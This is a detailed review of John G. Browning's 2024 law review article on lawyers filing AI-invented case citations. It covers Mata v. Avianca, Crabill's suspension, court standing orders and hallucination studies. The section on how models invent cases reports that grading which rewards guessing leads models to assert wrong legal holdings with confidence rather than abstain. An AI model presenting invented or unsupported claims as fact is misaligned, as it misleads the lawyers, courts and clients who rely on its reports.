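# John G. Browning's "Robot Lawyers Don't Have Disciplinary Hearings—Real Lawyers Do"

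## What does the article argue, and what was it responding to?

*Robot Lawyers Don't Have Disciplinary Hearings—Real Lawyers Do* (2024) is a law review article by John G. Browning, a retired Texas appeals court justice. It is about what can go wrong when lawyers use generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text in response to a prompt). The Georgia State University Law Review published it on 19 June 2024, at page 917 of volume 40, in an issue devoted to AI and law. That issue, *Volume 40, Issue 4* (2024), also has articles on access to justice, fairness in legal AI and deepfakes, as well as the keynote address from the review's annual symposium.

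OpenAI released ChatGPT in the autumn of 2022. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers, in Mata v. Avianca, over a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Similar cases followed around the country, some judges wrote AI rules for their own courtrooms, and bar associations set up committees. At the end of 2023 Chief Justice John Roberts devoted most of his annual report on the federal courts to AI, warning of invented cases and of confidential information leaking through AI tools. Browning opens with that report. He had already discussed ChatGPT in a September 2023 talk to the Texas bar's technology section, *Let's Chat About ChatGPT* (2023). There he recalled a conference that May at which nearly every speaker praised the new tools while he waited to hear from someone less enthusiastic.

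Browning was a partner in several national law firms before serving on Texas's Fifth District Court of Appeals, in Dallas. By the time of the article he was a professor at Faulkner University's law school and chaired the State Bar of Texas's taskforce on AI, so he is reporting in part on institutions he helped to run. He discloses this where the taskforce comes up, and notes that Roy Ferguson, the one state judge whose AI order he describes, also sat on it. None of this makes his facts wrong, but the teaching by the bar that he prefers to rules from the courts is the kind of work he was already doing.

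The article is mostly a survey. About nine pages recount six cases of misuse, and the next twenty cover the responses of judges, law firms, malpractice insurers, taskforces and ethics committees. Browning makes his argument in the introduction and the last two pages. The latest dates in the footnotes fall between January and March 2024, so his "to date" means the winter before publication. He calls Florida and California the "first (and only)" states whose ethics bodies had taken up lawyers' use of generative AI, and Ferguson's court the only state court with an AI order. Such statements were already dated by publication. Five days later, on the State Bar of Texas Podcast (2024), Browning described Ferguson as "one of the only" state judges to have issued such guidance.

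### How a language model comes to invent a case

American lawyers support an argument by citing earlier decisions. A citation names the parties and gives the decision's location. For example, "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 of volume 995 of the Federal Reporter, second series. A generative AI tool can write a citation without looking anything up. It uses a language model, which *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) defines as a function from text to text. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, written Pr[xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁]. It then selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

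Those probabilities come from training on an enormous body of text that includes many real citations. The model therefore reproduces the form of a citation very well, with two plausible names, a volume number, an abbreviation and a page, but the combination may not match a real decision. For a case that seldom appears in the training text, a wrong number can be as probable as the right one. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case on that page is actually Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co. False output that the tool presents as fact is usually called hallucination.

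A second cause is how developers train and grade models. If a test counts only right answers, a model can score higher by guessing than by saying "I don't know." Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, measured the effect on a legal task. The test has 5,314 passages from court opinions, each citing a case, and the model must pick that case's holding (the ruling it stands for) from several statements. In 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the right statement with a similar one from another case and included "none of these" as an option. Six generative models still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items. These were mostly cheaper models running with little reasoning, so the strongest models may do better.

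### Who answers for the error

Two separate authorities can act against a lawyer who files an invented case. The court hearing the case can impose a sanction, such as a fine or compulsory training. In federal civil cases it does so mainly under Rule 11, which makes whoever signs a filing vouch for its legal and factual basis. Discipline comes from the state, which licenses its lawyers, generally under the authority of its highest court, and can reprimand them, suspend them or take away their licences. Mata ended in a sanction, while in Colorado the state's disciplinary judge suspended a young lawyer, Zachariah Crabill, after the trial judge referred him. A court can also sanction a self-represented litigant, a person who conducts a case without a lawyer, but the disciplinary system doesn't apply because that person has no licence.

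Discipline depends on professional rules, and Browning names five duties in them that careless use of generative AI puts at risk.

- Competence means having the knowledge and taking the care that the work requires. Forty states had by 2022 added a duty of technology competence, to keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. A lawyer who has no idea that ChatGPT can make up a case falls short of it.
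- Confidentiality covers what the lawyer learns about the client. Pasting a client's documents into a public chatbot may pass them to outsiders.
- Supervision makes a lawyer answerable for the work of junior colleagues and of staff who are not lawyers, including whatever they got from a chatbot.
- Candor forbids false statements to a court and obliges the lawyer to correct any already made.
- Independent professional judgment means that the lawyer has to think the matter through personally. Someone who treats the software's draft as the finished product has not done that.

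Browning's cases illustrate some of these duties better than others. None of the six is about client information leaking through an AI tool. He relies instead on the Chief Justice's warning and an order from a Court of International Trade judge to show that danger.

### From the missing oath to "more education"

Browning argues that the person who signs a filing is responsible for it, whatever produced the text. Real lawyers take an oath and face discipline, whereas the "robot lawyers" that some people fear, he writes, "will swear no oaths" and will never face a disciplinary tribunal.

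Browning argues that Crabill's case is "a failure of character" rather than a failure of technology. ChatGPT did not stop Crabill from checking his research or telling the judge the truth. On the podcast, Browning made the same point about misuse in general, calling it "more an ethics issue" than a technology issue.

Finally, Browning doubts that courts need special orders on AI, because Rule 11 and its state counterparts already make lawyers vouch for what they file. He repeats the critics' description of such orders as "a solution in search of a problem". He argues that "more education, not more regulation, is the key" and considers guidance and teaching from bar organizations the more prudent course.

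The early steps mostly restate existing law and are hard to dispute, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Judge Brantley Starr of Dallas, whose order Browning quotes at length, also begins from the fact that the software's makers swore no oath, yet he concludes that lawyers must certify their filings. Education is also an odd remedy if misuse is a failure of character. By Browning's own account, Crabill discovered on the day of the hearing that his citations were worthless, kept quiet, and then blamed an intern. No course on language models would have taught him not to do that. Education suits lawyers who honestly did not know that the tool could invent a case, so its value as a remedy depends largely on how common such lawyers were.

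### What the surveys show about lawyers' understanding

Browning's main evidence is a 2023 survey by the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, which he reports inconsistently. In the abstract, he writes that 74% of lawyers expect to use generative AI in their practice within a year and that a "significantly lower percentage" understand it, but he gives no figure for the second group. In the body, 73% expect to use it and 73% claim to understand how it applies to their work, so there is no gap between the two. There, Browning finds it shocking that so many lawyers claim to understand AI after a year of fabricated citations, suggesting that they overrate themselves. They may well do so, but the survey can't establish this because it relies on lawyers' own reports of what they understand.

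He then cites a July 2023 survey by the National Judicial College, which trains judges, in which 76% of respondents had never tried generative AI and another 7% had tried it and were dissatisfied. He omits the remaining group. LawSnap's *AI and the Legal Profession* quotes the college's summary, which says that about 17% of the 332 judges who replied had tried the tool and liked it. So among judges who had tried it, the satisfied outnumbered the dissatisfied by more than two to one. Judges' inexperience is also poor evidence of what lawyers know.

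Later in the article, Browning cites a third survey, from the Thomson Reuters Institute. More than 80% of respondents at law firms saw some use for generative AI in legal work, but only 3% said their own firm was using it. Thomson Reuters published the survey in April 2023, two months before the Mata ruling, though Browning presents it as the mood "amid the fallout" from that ruling. Together, the surveys support the claim that few lawyers or judges had worked with these tools in 2023, but they are much weaker evidence of how many were using them in ignorance.

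Judges, at least, have since adopted AI more widely. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports that in a December 2025 survey, more than 60% of 112 federal judges had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. The two surveys asked different groups of judges, and the later one counted the AI features of legal databases as well as chatbots, so comparing them does not give a clear trend.

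### The Stanford study, and what newer tests have found

Browning closes with data on the software itself from *Large Legal Fictions*, a paper by Dahl and colleagues at Stanford and Yale. They randomly chose 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the federal courts and tested three general-purpose models, OpenAI's ChatGPT 3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They asked fourteen kinds of question, from whether a case exists to what its central holding is. For nine of these, they could check the answers against existing data. For the other five, they had no ready answer key, so they asked the model the same question twice and counted a hallucination whenever the two answers contradicted each other. This method doesn't catch a model that gives the same wrong answer twice, so its result is a minimum.

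The models were wrong about a court's core ruling at least 75% of the time, which is the figure Browning quotes. The error rate on the questions with checkable answers ranged from 69% for ChatGPT 3.5 to 88% for Llama 2. The models did worse on the trial courts than on the Supreme Court. They also tended to accept false premises, such as when they were asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in Obergefell, the same-sex marriage case, although she had not dissented.

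Browning writes that the study asked more than 200,000 questions across the three models, much as Bloomberg Law's *Popular AI Chatbots Found to Give Error-Ridden Legal Answers* (2024) had reported. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024), the researchers' own summary, gives the figure as more than 200,000 for each model. A revised version of the study in April 2024, two months before Browning's article was published, brought the total above 800,000 and added GPT-4, which was wrong 58% of the time.

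These results are now dated, and newer ones depend heavily on the task. Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested ChatGPT, three specialised legal products and a control group of lawyers on 200 ordinary American legal research questions. ChatGPT answered 80% accurately and the lawyers 71%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Models have done far worse at recalling particular authorities from memory, which is closer to what the Stanford study tested. *LegalCiteBench* (2026), by Chen, Yin and Zhou, found that 20 of 21 models gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time on the tasks that relied most on such recall.

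Giving a model source documents reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems that retrieve passages of law and answer from them, using European data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of the answers contained at least one claim that the evidence did not support.

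The work of Liu and colleagues is the best modern counterpart for Browning's purposes because it measures the error that got the lawyers he discusses into trouble. They gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive versions of ChatGPT, each the default for free users at the time, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About a quarter of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The share fell to 1.23% with the mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. They counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or the name did not match the reference, so they did not count real cases cited for something they never held. At the GPT-5.1 rate, a brief with fifteen citations would contain one false citation on average.

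## What went wrong in the six cases, and how common are such cases now?

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. His lawyer was Steven Schwartz of Levidow, Levidow & Oberman. When Avianca moved the case to a federal court where Schwartz could not appear, his colleague Peter LoDuca became the lawyer of record, but Schwartz kept doing the work. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel that sets a two-year limit for claims. Schwartz wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that limit.

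In *Mata v. Avianca*, the sanctions ruling he issued that June, Judge Kevin Castel traced almost day by day what the two lawyers did next. Their firm's research service gave only limited access to federal cases, so Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". He asked it to argue his point and then to "show me more cases". It produced summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist, and he never had the full text of any of them. Of the duties Browning lists, the one Schwartz failed to meet was competence, since he understood neither the tool nor the area of law.

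On 1 March LoDuca signed the filing under penalty of perjury. He had checked its style and grammar but had read none of the cases it cited, which is a clear failure of independent judgment. It is less clearly a failure of supervision, because he and his colleague had worked together for more than 25 years and neither was junior to the other.

Avianca's lawyers replied on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases, and they named seven of them. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, and later testified that he had assumed the cases were unpublished or hard to access. From this point the lawyers' duty of candor was at stake, but neither ever withdrew the filing.

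Castel searched for the cases himself and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine. LoDuca got more time by telling the court that he was on vacation, though it was Schwartz who was away. On 25 April LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written. It attached ChatGPT's excerpts and described them as what an unnamed "online database" had made available. One of them, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about missing a flight to New York. The affidavit did not mention that Schwartz had looked for the full decision and failed to find it. On 25 May, after Castel had threatened sanctions, Schwartz admitted for the first time that he had used ChatGPT, and described it as a supplement to his research. At the hearing on 8 June he conceded that it had been all of his research.

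The cover-up mattered more than the first mistake because of how Rule 11 works. If the opposing side asks for sanctions, the lawyer gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing, and after that a judge can penalise conduct that was merely unreasonable. In Mata, Castel raised sanctions on his own initiative. In that situation, his appeals court requires subjective bad faith, meaning that the lawyer knew a statement was false or deliberately avoided finding out. "Poor and sloppy research" would not have met that test. Castel wrote that the record "now would look quite different" if the lawyers had come clean soon after Avianca's reply or his own April orders. But he held that LoDuca had already acted in bad faith by signing the original filing without any inquiry.

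Castel imposed one $5,000 penalty jointly on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake decision, enclosing his ruling. Browning wrongly reports that each lawyer was fined $5,000 and that Castel ordered training and letters of apology. Castel ordered no training, because the firm had already arranged some, and no apology, because "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology".

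He attached the Varghese text to his ruling as an example. As a result, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, both added the full text of the fake case, with links to the other fakes it cited. They removed it within a few days.

### Cohen, where the client used the tool

Nine months later another judge of the same court applied the same test and reached the opposite result. Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, was asking the court to end his post-prison supervision early. He emailed three cases, with summaries, to his own lawyer, David Schwartz (not the Schwartz in Mata). Cohen had got them from Google Bard, a chatbot that he too mistook for a kind of search engine. Schwartz believed that they came from Danya Perry, a respected trial lawyer who had commented on his draft, and he filed them unchecked.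 The prosecutors did not notice the problem, but Perry did after she joined the case, and she told the judge that she could not verify the citations.

Judge Jesse Furman (2024), in *United States v. Cohen*, called Schwartz's conduct "embarrassing and certainly negligent, perhaps even grossly negligent". But he accepted that Schwartz had made an honest mistake, had learned of it only from the court's order and would have withdrawn the citations at once if given the chance. Without bad faith, Furman could not impose a sanction. Bloomberg Law's *Michael Cohen Lawyer Who Cited Bogus Cases Avoids Sanctions* (2024) reported that Cohen was not sanctioned either. Furman refused to end Cohen's supervision early, not over the citations but because Cohen had testified in October 2023 that he lied when he pleaded guilty to tax evasion.

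Furman ruled on 20 March 2024, three months before Browning's article appeared, but Browning's account stops in December 2023. Browning also introduces the case as one of two involving "seasoned attorneys who were all too quick to trust in generative AI". By his own account, however, the client trusted the chatbot. The lawyer mistakenly trusted what he thought was a colleague's research, an error lawyers could make long before ChatGPT.

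### Lee and Block, where AI use was an inference

In Ex parte Lee, a man awaiting trial in Texas on charges of sexually assaulting a child wanted his bail cut from $400,000 to $15,000. The argument section of his lawyer's brief relied on five cases. It gave citations for three of them to the Southwest Reporter, a standard series of published decisions, but none of the three was there. Two of the citations led to unrelated cases from Missouri. The prosecution pointed this out, and the defence neither disputed the point nor corrected the brief. The appeals court held that such a brief gave it nothing to review, so the defendant lost.

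The court explained in a footnote why it suspected AI. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces the footnote in *Court Notes Apparently Nonexistent Precedents Cited in Brief*. "Based upon a recent Texas Bar CLE" (a continuing education class for lawyers) presented by John G. Browning, the judges wrote, it appeared that AI might have prepared at least the argument section. Browning quotes the second half of that sentence but omits the half that names him. The court thus relied on his own class to infer AI use in a case he presents as an example of AI misuse. He also gives only one of the court's two reasons for not reporting the lawyer to the state bar, that it had dealt with the appeal anyway. The other was that it had "no information regarding why the briefing is illogical".

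In a similar case in Los Angeles, Dennis Block's eviction firm filed a brief in April 2023 that the opposing lawyer, Lydia Nicholson, found suspicious. Nicholson showed that many of the cases it cited were fake, and Judge Ian Fusselman, after checking for himself, fined Block $999. The firm blamed a first-year lawyer who had relied on "online research" and had since left. This was a failure of supervision whatever the research consisted of, but Browning cites no finding or admission that it involved ChatGPT. His abstract refers to "mass-generated eviction pleadings", though the article describes one brief. The abstract also lists Georgia among the places where lawyers had misused AI, but none of the six cases comes from there.

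### Michel, where the problem was a closing argument

Pras Michel, a former Fugees rapper, stood trial in 2023 over a conspiracy to funnel illegal contributions to Barack Obama's 2012 campaign. After his conviction, he hired a new lawyer and asked for a new trial, partly because his first lawyer, David Kenner, had used an AI tool to prepare the closing argument. According to the motion, the tool credited a Puff Daddy song to the Fugees, confused separate alleged schemes and missed weaknesses in the prosecution's case. The motion also accused Kenner of having an undisclosed financial stake in the tool's maker, EyeLevel.AI, which the company denied. Its co-founder confirmed the software had written a first draft of the closing, but said it helps human lawyers rather than replacing them.

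Browning wrote before Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly refused Michel a new trial in August 2024. This is the only one of the six cases in which nobody alleged an invented citation. Browning uses the case to ask whether a lawyer must tell the client, or the judge, that AI helped write an argument, and whether a bad AI draft could lead to a malpractice claim.

### Was Crabill's case "a failure of character"?

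When Browning wrote the article, only one of the six cases had ended in professional discipline, with the suspension of Zachariah Crabill in Colorado. The state's chief regulator of lawyers knew of no earlier case there involving AI, according to the Denver Gazette's *Disciplinary judge approves lawyer’s suspension for using ChatGPT to generate fake cases*.

Browning writes that Crabill was suspended for a year and a day. The Presiding Disciplinary Judge's *People v. Zachariah C. Crabill* (2023) adds that he had to serve only 90 days if he completed two years of probation. Both sides had agreed to those terms.

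Crabill broke four rules. Two of them, on competence and diligence, concern the motion he filed on 4 May 2023 for a client who faced a judgment of more than $30,000. Law Week Colorado's *Colorado Lawyer Cited Fake Cases in Motion Written with ChatGPT* reported that the motion cited three invented cases. Crabill had read none of them, and he had never drafted such a motion before. *Colorado Atty Suspended For Using 'Sham' ChatGPT Case Law* reported that, by his own account, he first spent more than six hours going through templates and his firm's old motions. The other two rules, on false statements and dishonesty, concern his silence and his lie at the hearing.

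"A failure of character" is a fair description of what Crabill did at the hearing. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, took much the same view in *90-Day Suspension of Colorado Lawyer Who Filed ChatGPT-Written Motion with Hallucinated Cases*, commenting that the main problem looked like the cover-up, not the blind reliance. The phrase is less convincing for the filing, which reads more like the work of a beginner out of his depth. Bryan Garner, who writes on legal language for the ABA Journal, would be less forgiving. He distinguishes ordinary carelessness, which suggests haste, from uncritical reliance on made-up authority, which suggests that the lawyer has stopped exercising judgment.

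Browning also applies his verdict to "other instances involving attorney use of generative AI". Cohen is a counterexample, because the judge found carelessness but no dishonesty. A lapse of character also doesn't rule out a failure of technology. If ChatGPT had given Crabill real cases, or none, he would have had nothing to hide at the hearing. Better software should reduce the number of cases if technology is the main cause, but make little difference if character is.

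### How many cases there are now

The best-known count comes from Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris and started a public database of court decisions in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases by late November 2026. The database had 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth, which was not yet over. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and calls hallucination "mostly a technical issue". He also thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

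Most of the cases in Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, fall outside Browning's subject because the person who filed the false material had no lawyer. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports more than 800 cases worldwide involving licensed lawyers. According to UNC Law Library's reading of the same data, lawyers accounted for about 40% of 1,058 cases in the United States at the start of June. Browning's statement that Mata was the first case of a lawyer misusing generative AI also needs qualifying. The database lists a Brazilian lawyer whom an electoral court fined in April 2023, two months before the Mata ruling, over a submission written partly with ChatGPT.

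Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out bare allegations, apart from a few decisions that he includes at his discretion. He does not try to cover every false citation, and he misses any that nobody noticed, that a lawyer quietly corrected or that a judge dealt with without a written decision. State courts are probably under-represented, since they hear the vast majority of American cases but account for only about 340 of the 1,058.

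The database also lags behind events, because a court may rule months after the filing, as in Mata, and Charlotin may find the ruling later still. On 17 May 2026 he had 1,455 cases. If his quarterly figures go by date of decision, 1,406 of the cases he now lists were decided before April. That would leave only 49 for the first half of a quarter that now shows 435, so he must have added many of that quarter's cases later. The latest quarters will probably grow in the same way, so the decline may be smaller than it looks.

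His explanation is plausible but unproven. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in Fletcher v. Experian that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news stories, training and warnings from judges. If the numbers did then begin to fall, better software is a more plausible explanation than lawyers suddenly becoming more conscientious. But more careful checking could have the same effect, and so could judges deciding that fake citations are no longer worth writing about.

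Liu and colleagues' tests of successive ChatGPT versions only partly support Charlotin's view, since the rate of false citations rose again with GPT-5.1. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* adds that newer models put more citations into each document and cite less familiar cases, which take longer to check. However, Liu and colleagues' tests stop at a model from late 2025, so they cannot show how the tools of mid-2026 performed.

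### From invented cases to subtler errors

Texas Lawyer reported on 16 November 2026 that subtler mistakes may be replacing invented cases, so fewer invented cases need not mean fewer errors. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a similar observation the Fifth Circuit made in February, that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law.

Searching for the citation quickly exposes an invented case, but not a real case cited for something it never held. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a reader who only skims the case may also miss the error, because the case often deals with a related area of law. Someone has to read it properly. Hicks describes errors that are even harder to see, drawing on tests of AI-written briefs by the legal software company Harvey. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on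 decisions that a court had since set aside, needlessly conceded points, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice a needless concession. An early complaint about such hard-to-see errors was that Michel's closing argument missed weaknesses in the prosecution's case.

These errors are not new. Charlotin's entry for Mata lists seven misrepresented cases alongside ten invented ones. The proportion of misrepresented cases may have changed since then, but none of these accounts measures it. A shift towards subtle errors would make the falling totals less reliable, because Charlotin can record only what a court has noticed. If lawyers and their software now make fewer crude errors and more subtle ones, his count would fall even if the number of flawed filings stayed the same.

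## Should courts make lawyers disclose or certify their use of AI?

On 30 May 2023, three days after the New York Times reported on the filing in Mata, Judge Brantley Starr of Dallas issued the first American standing order on generative AI. A standing order is an instruction that applies to every case before a judge or court. Browning describes more than a dozen such orders on AI, and their requirements differ widely.

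- Starr wanted a certificate from everyone who appeared before him, whether or not they used AI. It had to state either that generative AI would draft no part of any filing, or that a human being would check whatever it drafted against printed law reports or a traditional legal database.
- Judge Michael Baylson of Pennsylvania asked nothing of people who had not used AI. Anyone who had used it "in any way" had to disclose the fact and certify that every citation was accurate.
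- Judge Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade required a notice naming the program and the passages it had drafted. The filer also had to certify that using it had not exposed confidential information to anyone unauthorised.
- Judge Arun Subramanian of New York required no paperwork. He allowed ChatGPT and reminded lawyers that they must personally confirm the accuracy of any research they did with it.
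- Judge Michael Newman of Ohio banned AI from the preparation of filings, except for information from search engines such as Westlaw or Google. Lawyers who discovered AI in any document in their case had to tell him immediately.

Such orders were rare at first. Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* counted 23 in February 2024, from about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal district and magistrate judges. By mid-2026, Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, a law firm's online tracker, had 145 entries that required disclosure, verification or both, and five that prohibited AI. The tracker lists individual court decisions as well as orders and rules, so these figures are not counts of courts, but they show that courts were still adding requirements. Yeary (2026), writing in April, saw courts moving from punishing bad filings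 towards setting conditions for filing. One of her examples is Judge Broderick of New York, who requires any party that prepares a filing with generative AI to disclose that use.

### The case against the orders

Browning's objections closely follow those in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023), an article by two computer scientists, one of them also a lawyer, and a retired federal judge. It had already called the orders a "mosaic of inconsistent, individual standing orders". Browning's last pages repeat that image and several of the article's examples in nearly the same words, but he does not cite it in his footnotes. The two articles are therefore better read as one argument than as two independent criticisms.

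The first argument against orders to disclose or certify AI use is that they are redundant, because Rule 11 already makes lawyers vouch for what they file. Grossman, Grimm and Brown doubt that one more order will make a lawyer check citations if the prospect of Rule 11 sanctions, public humiliation and the loss of a licence does not.

Lawyers may also be unable to tell whether they have used generative AI. Carolyn Elefant, a lawyer, wrote to the Fifth Circuit about a rule it was considering. She had found her cases with the ordinary search in Casetext, a legal research product. She knew that the company's separate AI assistant used generative AI, but couldn't work out whether the search did too. The orders' wording often makes this harder. Many treat "AI" and "generative AI" as the same thing, according to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026).

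Browning also worries that disclosure will discourage lawyers from using helpful tools. Two California judges advised lawyers to keep every prompt they used in preparing a filing, in case the prompts became relevant. Grossman told Law360 that many lawyers would respond by avoiding AI altogether, partly to protect their work product, the preparatory material they can normally keep from the other side.

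Finally, the orders conflict. A lawyer might, for example, find her cases with Westlaw's ordinary search and then have Grammarly, a writing assistant with generative AI features, rephrase some of her sentences.

Starr's certificate was due when the lawyer first appeared in the case, so she would have had to predict how she would work. Using Westlaw's search wouldn't matter, because it drafts nothing. But a sentence that Grammarly has rephrased is arguably language "drafted by" generative AI, so the safe course would have been to promise that a human would check any such language. She could have used Westlaw for the checking and would not have had to name either tool.

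In Baylson's court, she would probably have had to disclose both tools, since his order covered AI of every kind. She would also have had to certify every citation, although neither tool had written any of them. Newman exempted Westlaw but not Grammarly. Under a literal reading, her brief would have violated his order because Grammarly had reworded a few sentences.

So Browning is right to complain about inconsistency. But the problem in this example arises because the lawyer's duty depends on the tool she uses. If all three judges had required her only to certify that she had checked every citation, whatever its source, she could have filed the same statement in each court.

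### What an order can add to Rule 11

Browning calls the objection that such rules are redundant "valid criticism", but adds that judges are also concerned about people who represent themselves. He cites three cases in which such people relied on decisions that did not exist. In one of them, the Fifth Circuit dismissed the appeal partly for that reason.

This doesn't answer the objection legally, because Rule 11 binds unrepresented parties who sign filings just as it binds lawyers. It is a better answer in practice, because someone handling a first lawsuit alone may never have heard of Rule 11, and a notice from the judge may be their only warning. Starr's order, as first reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates*, applied only to attorneys, but he soon extended it to self-represented litigants. Even Grossman, Grimm and Brown make an exception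 here and would let courts require people without lawyers to disclose help from AI, much as some bar ethics committees require disclosure when a lawyer has helped behind the scenes.

Bans on AI are harder to defend. The federal court for eastern Missouri barred self-represented litigants from using generative AI to draft any part of their filings. Daniel Linna, who teaches law and technology at Northwestern, objected in Law360 that bans take help away from people who can't afford a lawyer and don't qualify for legal aid. He suggested that judges check those litigants' citations themselves, with the research tools courts already have.

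Two judges defended their orders in comments to Law360. Peter Kang of California said that lawyers kept pleading ignorance of AI's errors to escape sanctions, so he saw his order as a way to educate them. Gene Pratter of Pennsylvania wanted lawyers to put "their own skin in the game".

Kang's reason weakens Browning's case for treating education and regulation as alternatives, because an order that explains the risk also teaches lawyers about it. It reaches them in the court where they are about to file, even if they never attend a class on AI. When Browning calls the courts' approach "draconian", he lists bans, disclosures and certifications but leaves out reminders like Subramanian's, which he described without complaint seventeen pages earlier.

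Two of Browning's cases show where such orders could help. In Mata, Steven Schwartz thought ChatGPT was a search engine. Starr's order warned that these tools "make stuff up—even quotes and citations", which Schwartz did not know. In the Cohen case, the lawyer believed that a respected colleague had found the citations, so he could honestly have signed Starr's certificate and would have had nothing to disclose to Baylson. A requirement to certify every citation would have made him notice that he had checked none.

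Raymond Brescia, a law professor at Albany, makes the fullest scholarly case for letting judges try different orders. Brescia (2024) draws on New Governance, a theory of regulation for fast-changing fields. Under this theory, regulators set broad standards, consult the people affected, let local bodies experiment and rely on self-certification, with penalties in reserve. In his view, the orders add a little "friction" that makes people think before filing, while sanctions remain available afterwards. He accepts that the result is a patchwork, but argues that courts can learn from it which approach works and eventually write a single federal rule.

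This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about inconsistency if somebody measures the results. Brescia thought it was too early to judge. He wrote that courts with orders did not seem to have received tainted filings, but that the orders covered so few cases that this could be coincidence. The pattern did not last. From December 2023, the federal court for eastern Texas required lawyers to verify any computer-generated content. Yet in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) lists rulings on lawyers' hallucinated filings, including one from that court in November 2024. One case doesn't show that the requirement failed, which would take comparing error rates in courts with and without such rules.

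### Do tools built for law avoid the problem?

Browning worries partly that disclosure rules will deter lawyers from using the safer AI products. He writes that Casetext, Bloomberg's Brief Analyzer and Clearbrief are designed to speed up research "while avoiding the problem of hallucinations". He also sees "no risk of fake citations" in the AI features that let users search Westlaw and LexisNexis in ordinary language.

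The second claim is sound for a search that only returns a list of real documents. It does not hold for a feature that writes an answer, because the answer can misstate a real case. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested AI systems from leading legal research companies and found that they hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. This is not a rate of invented cases, since misdescribing a real case can also count as a hallucination. The American Bar Association quotes the result in an ethics opinion, which Browning and Brescia reprint in *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*, their materials for a joint presentation. The opinion cites a version of the study dated 26 June 2024, a week after Browning's article, so he can't be faulted for leaving the result out.

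The 2026 tests by Das and colleagues support the same conclusion, although they used European law, so their results don't apply directly to today's American products. David Coale, a Texas appellate lawyer, recommends Westlaw's AI research product but claims less for it than Browning does for his examples. In *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (2026), he writes that the product "minimizes" hallucinations by confining the model to Westlaw's own cases, and that it links to each case it cites so the lawyer can check.

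Some judges make no exception for specialised products. Starr's order named both ChatGPT and Harvey, an AI product for lawyers. Another order, quoted in LMICK's *State and Federal Court Orders Regarding AI Usage*, names Harvey and CoCounsel, Casetext's assistant. The test results support these judges in requiring lawyers to check the output. They are weaker support for requiring disclosure, because a court can't tell whether citations are right from the name of the product a lawyer used.

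### The Fifth Circuit's proposed certificate

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a rule for every case before it. On 21 November 2023 it posted its *Notice of Proposed Amendment to 5th Cir. R. 32.3* and invited comments until 4 January 2024. Lawyers there already certify on a form that their briefs meet the limits on length and typeface. The proposal added two boxes to that form. The filer would tick one to state either that no generative AI program had helped draft the document, or that one had and a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy and approved it. The court could strike the document and sanction the signer for a material misrepresentation.

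Browning calls this the only federal court to have given notice of a proposed rule on generative AI, but he overlooks the Eastern District of Texas, which had amended its local rules that October.

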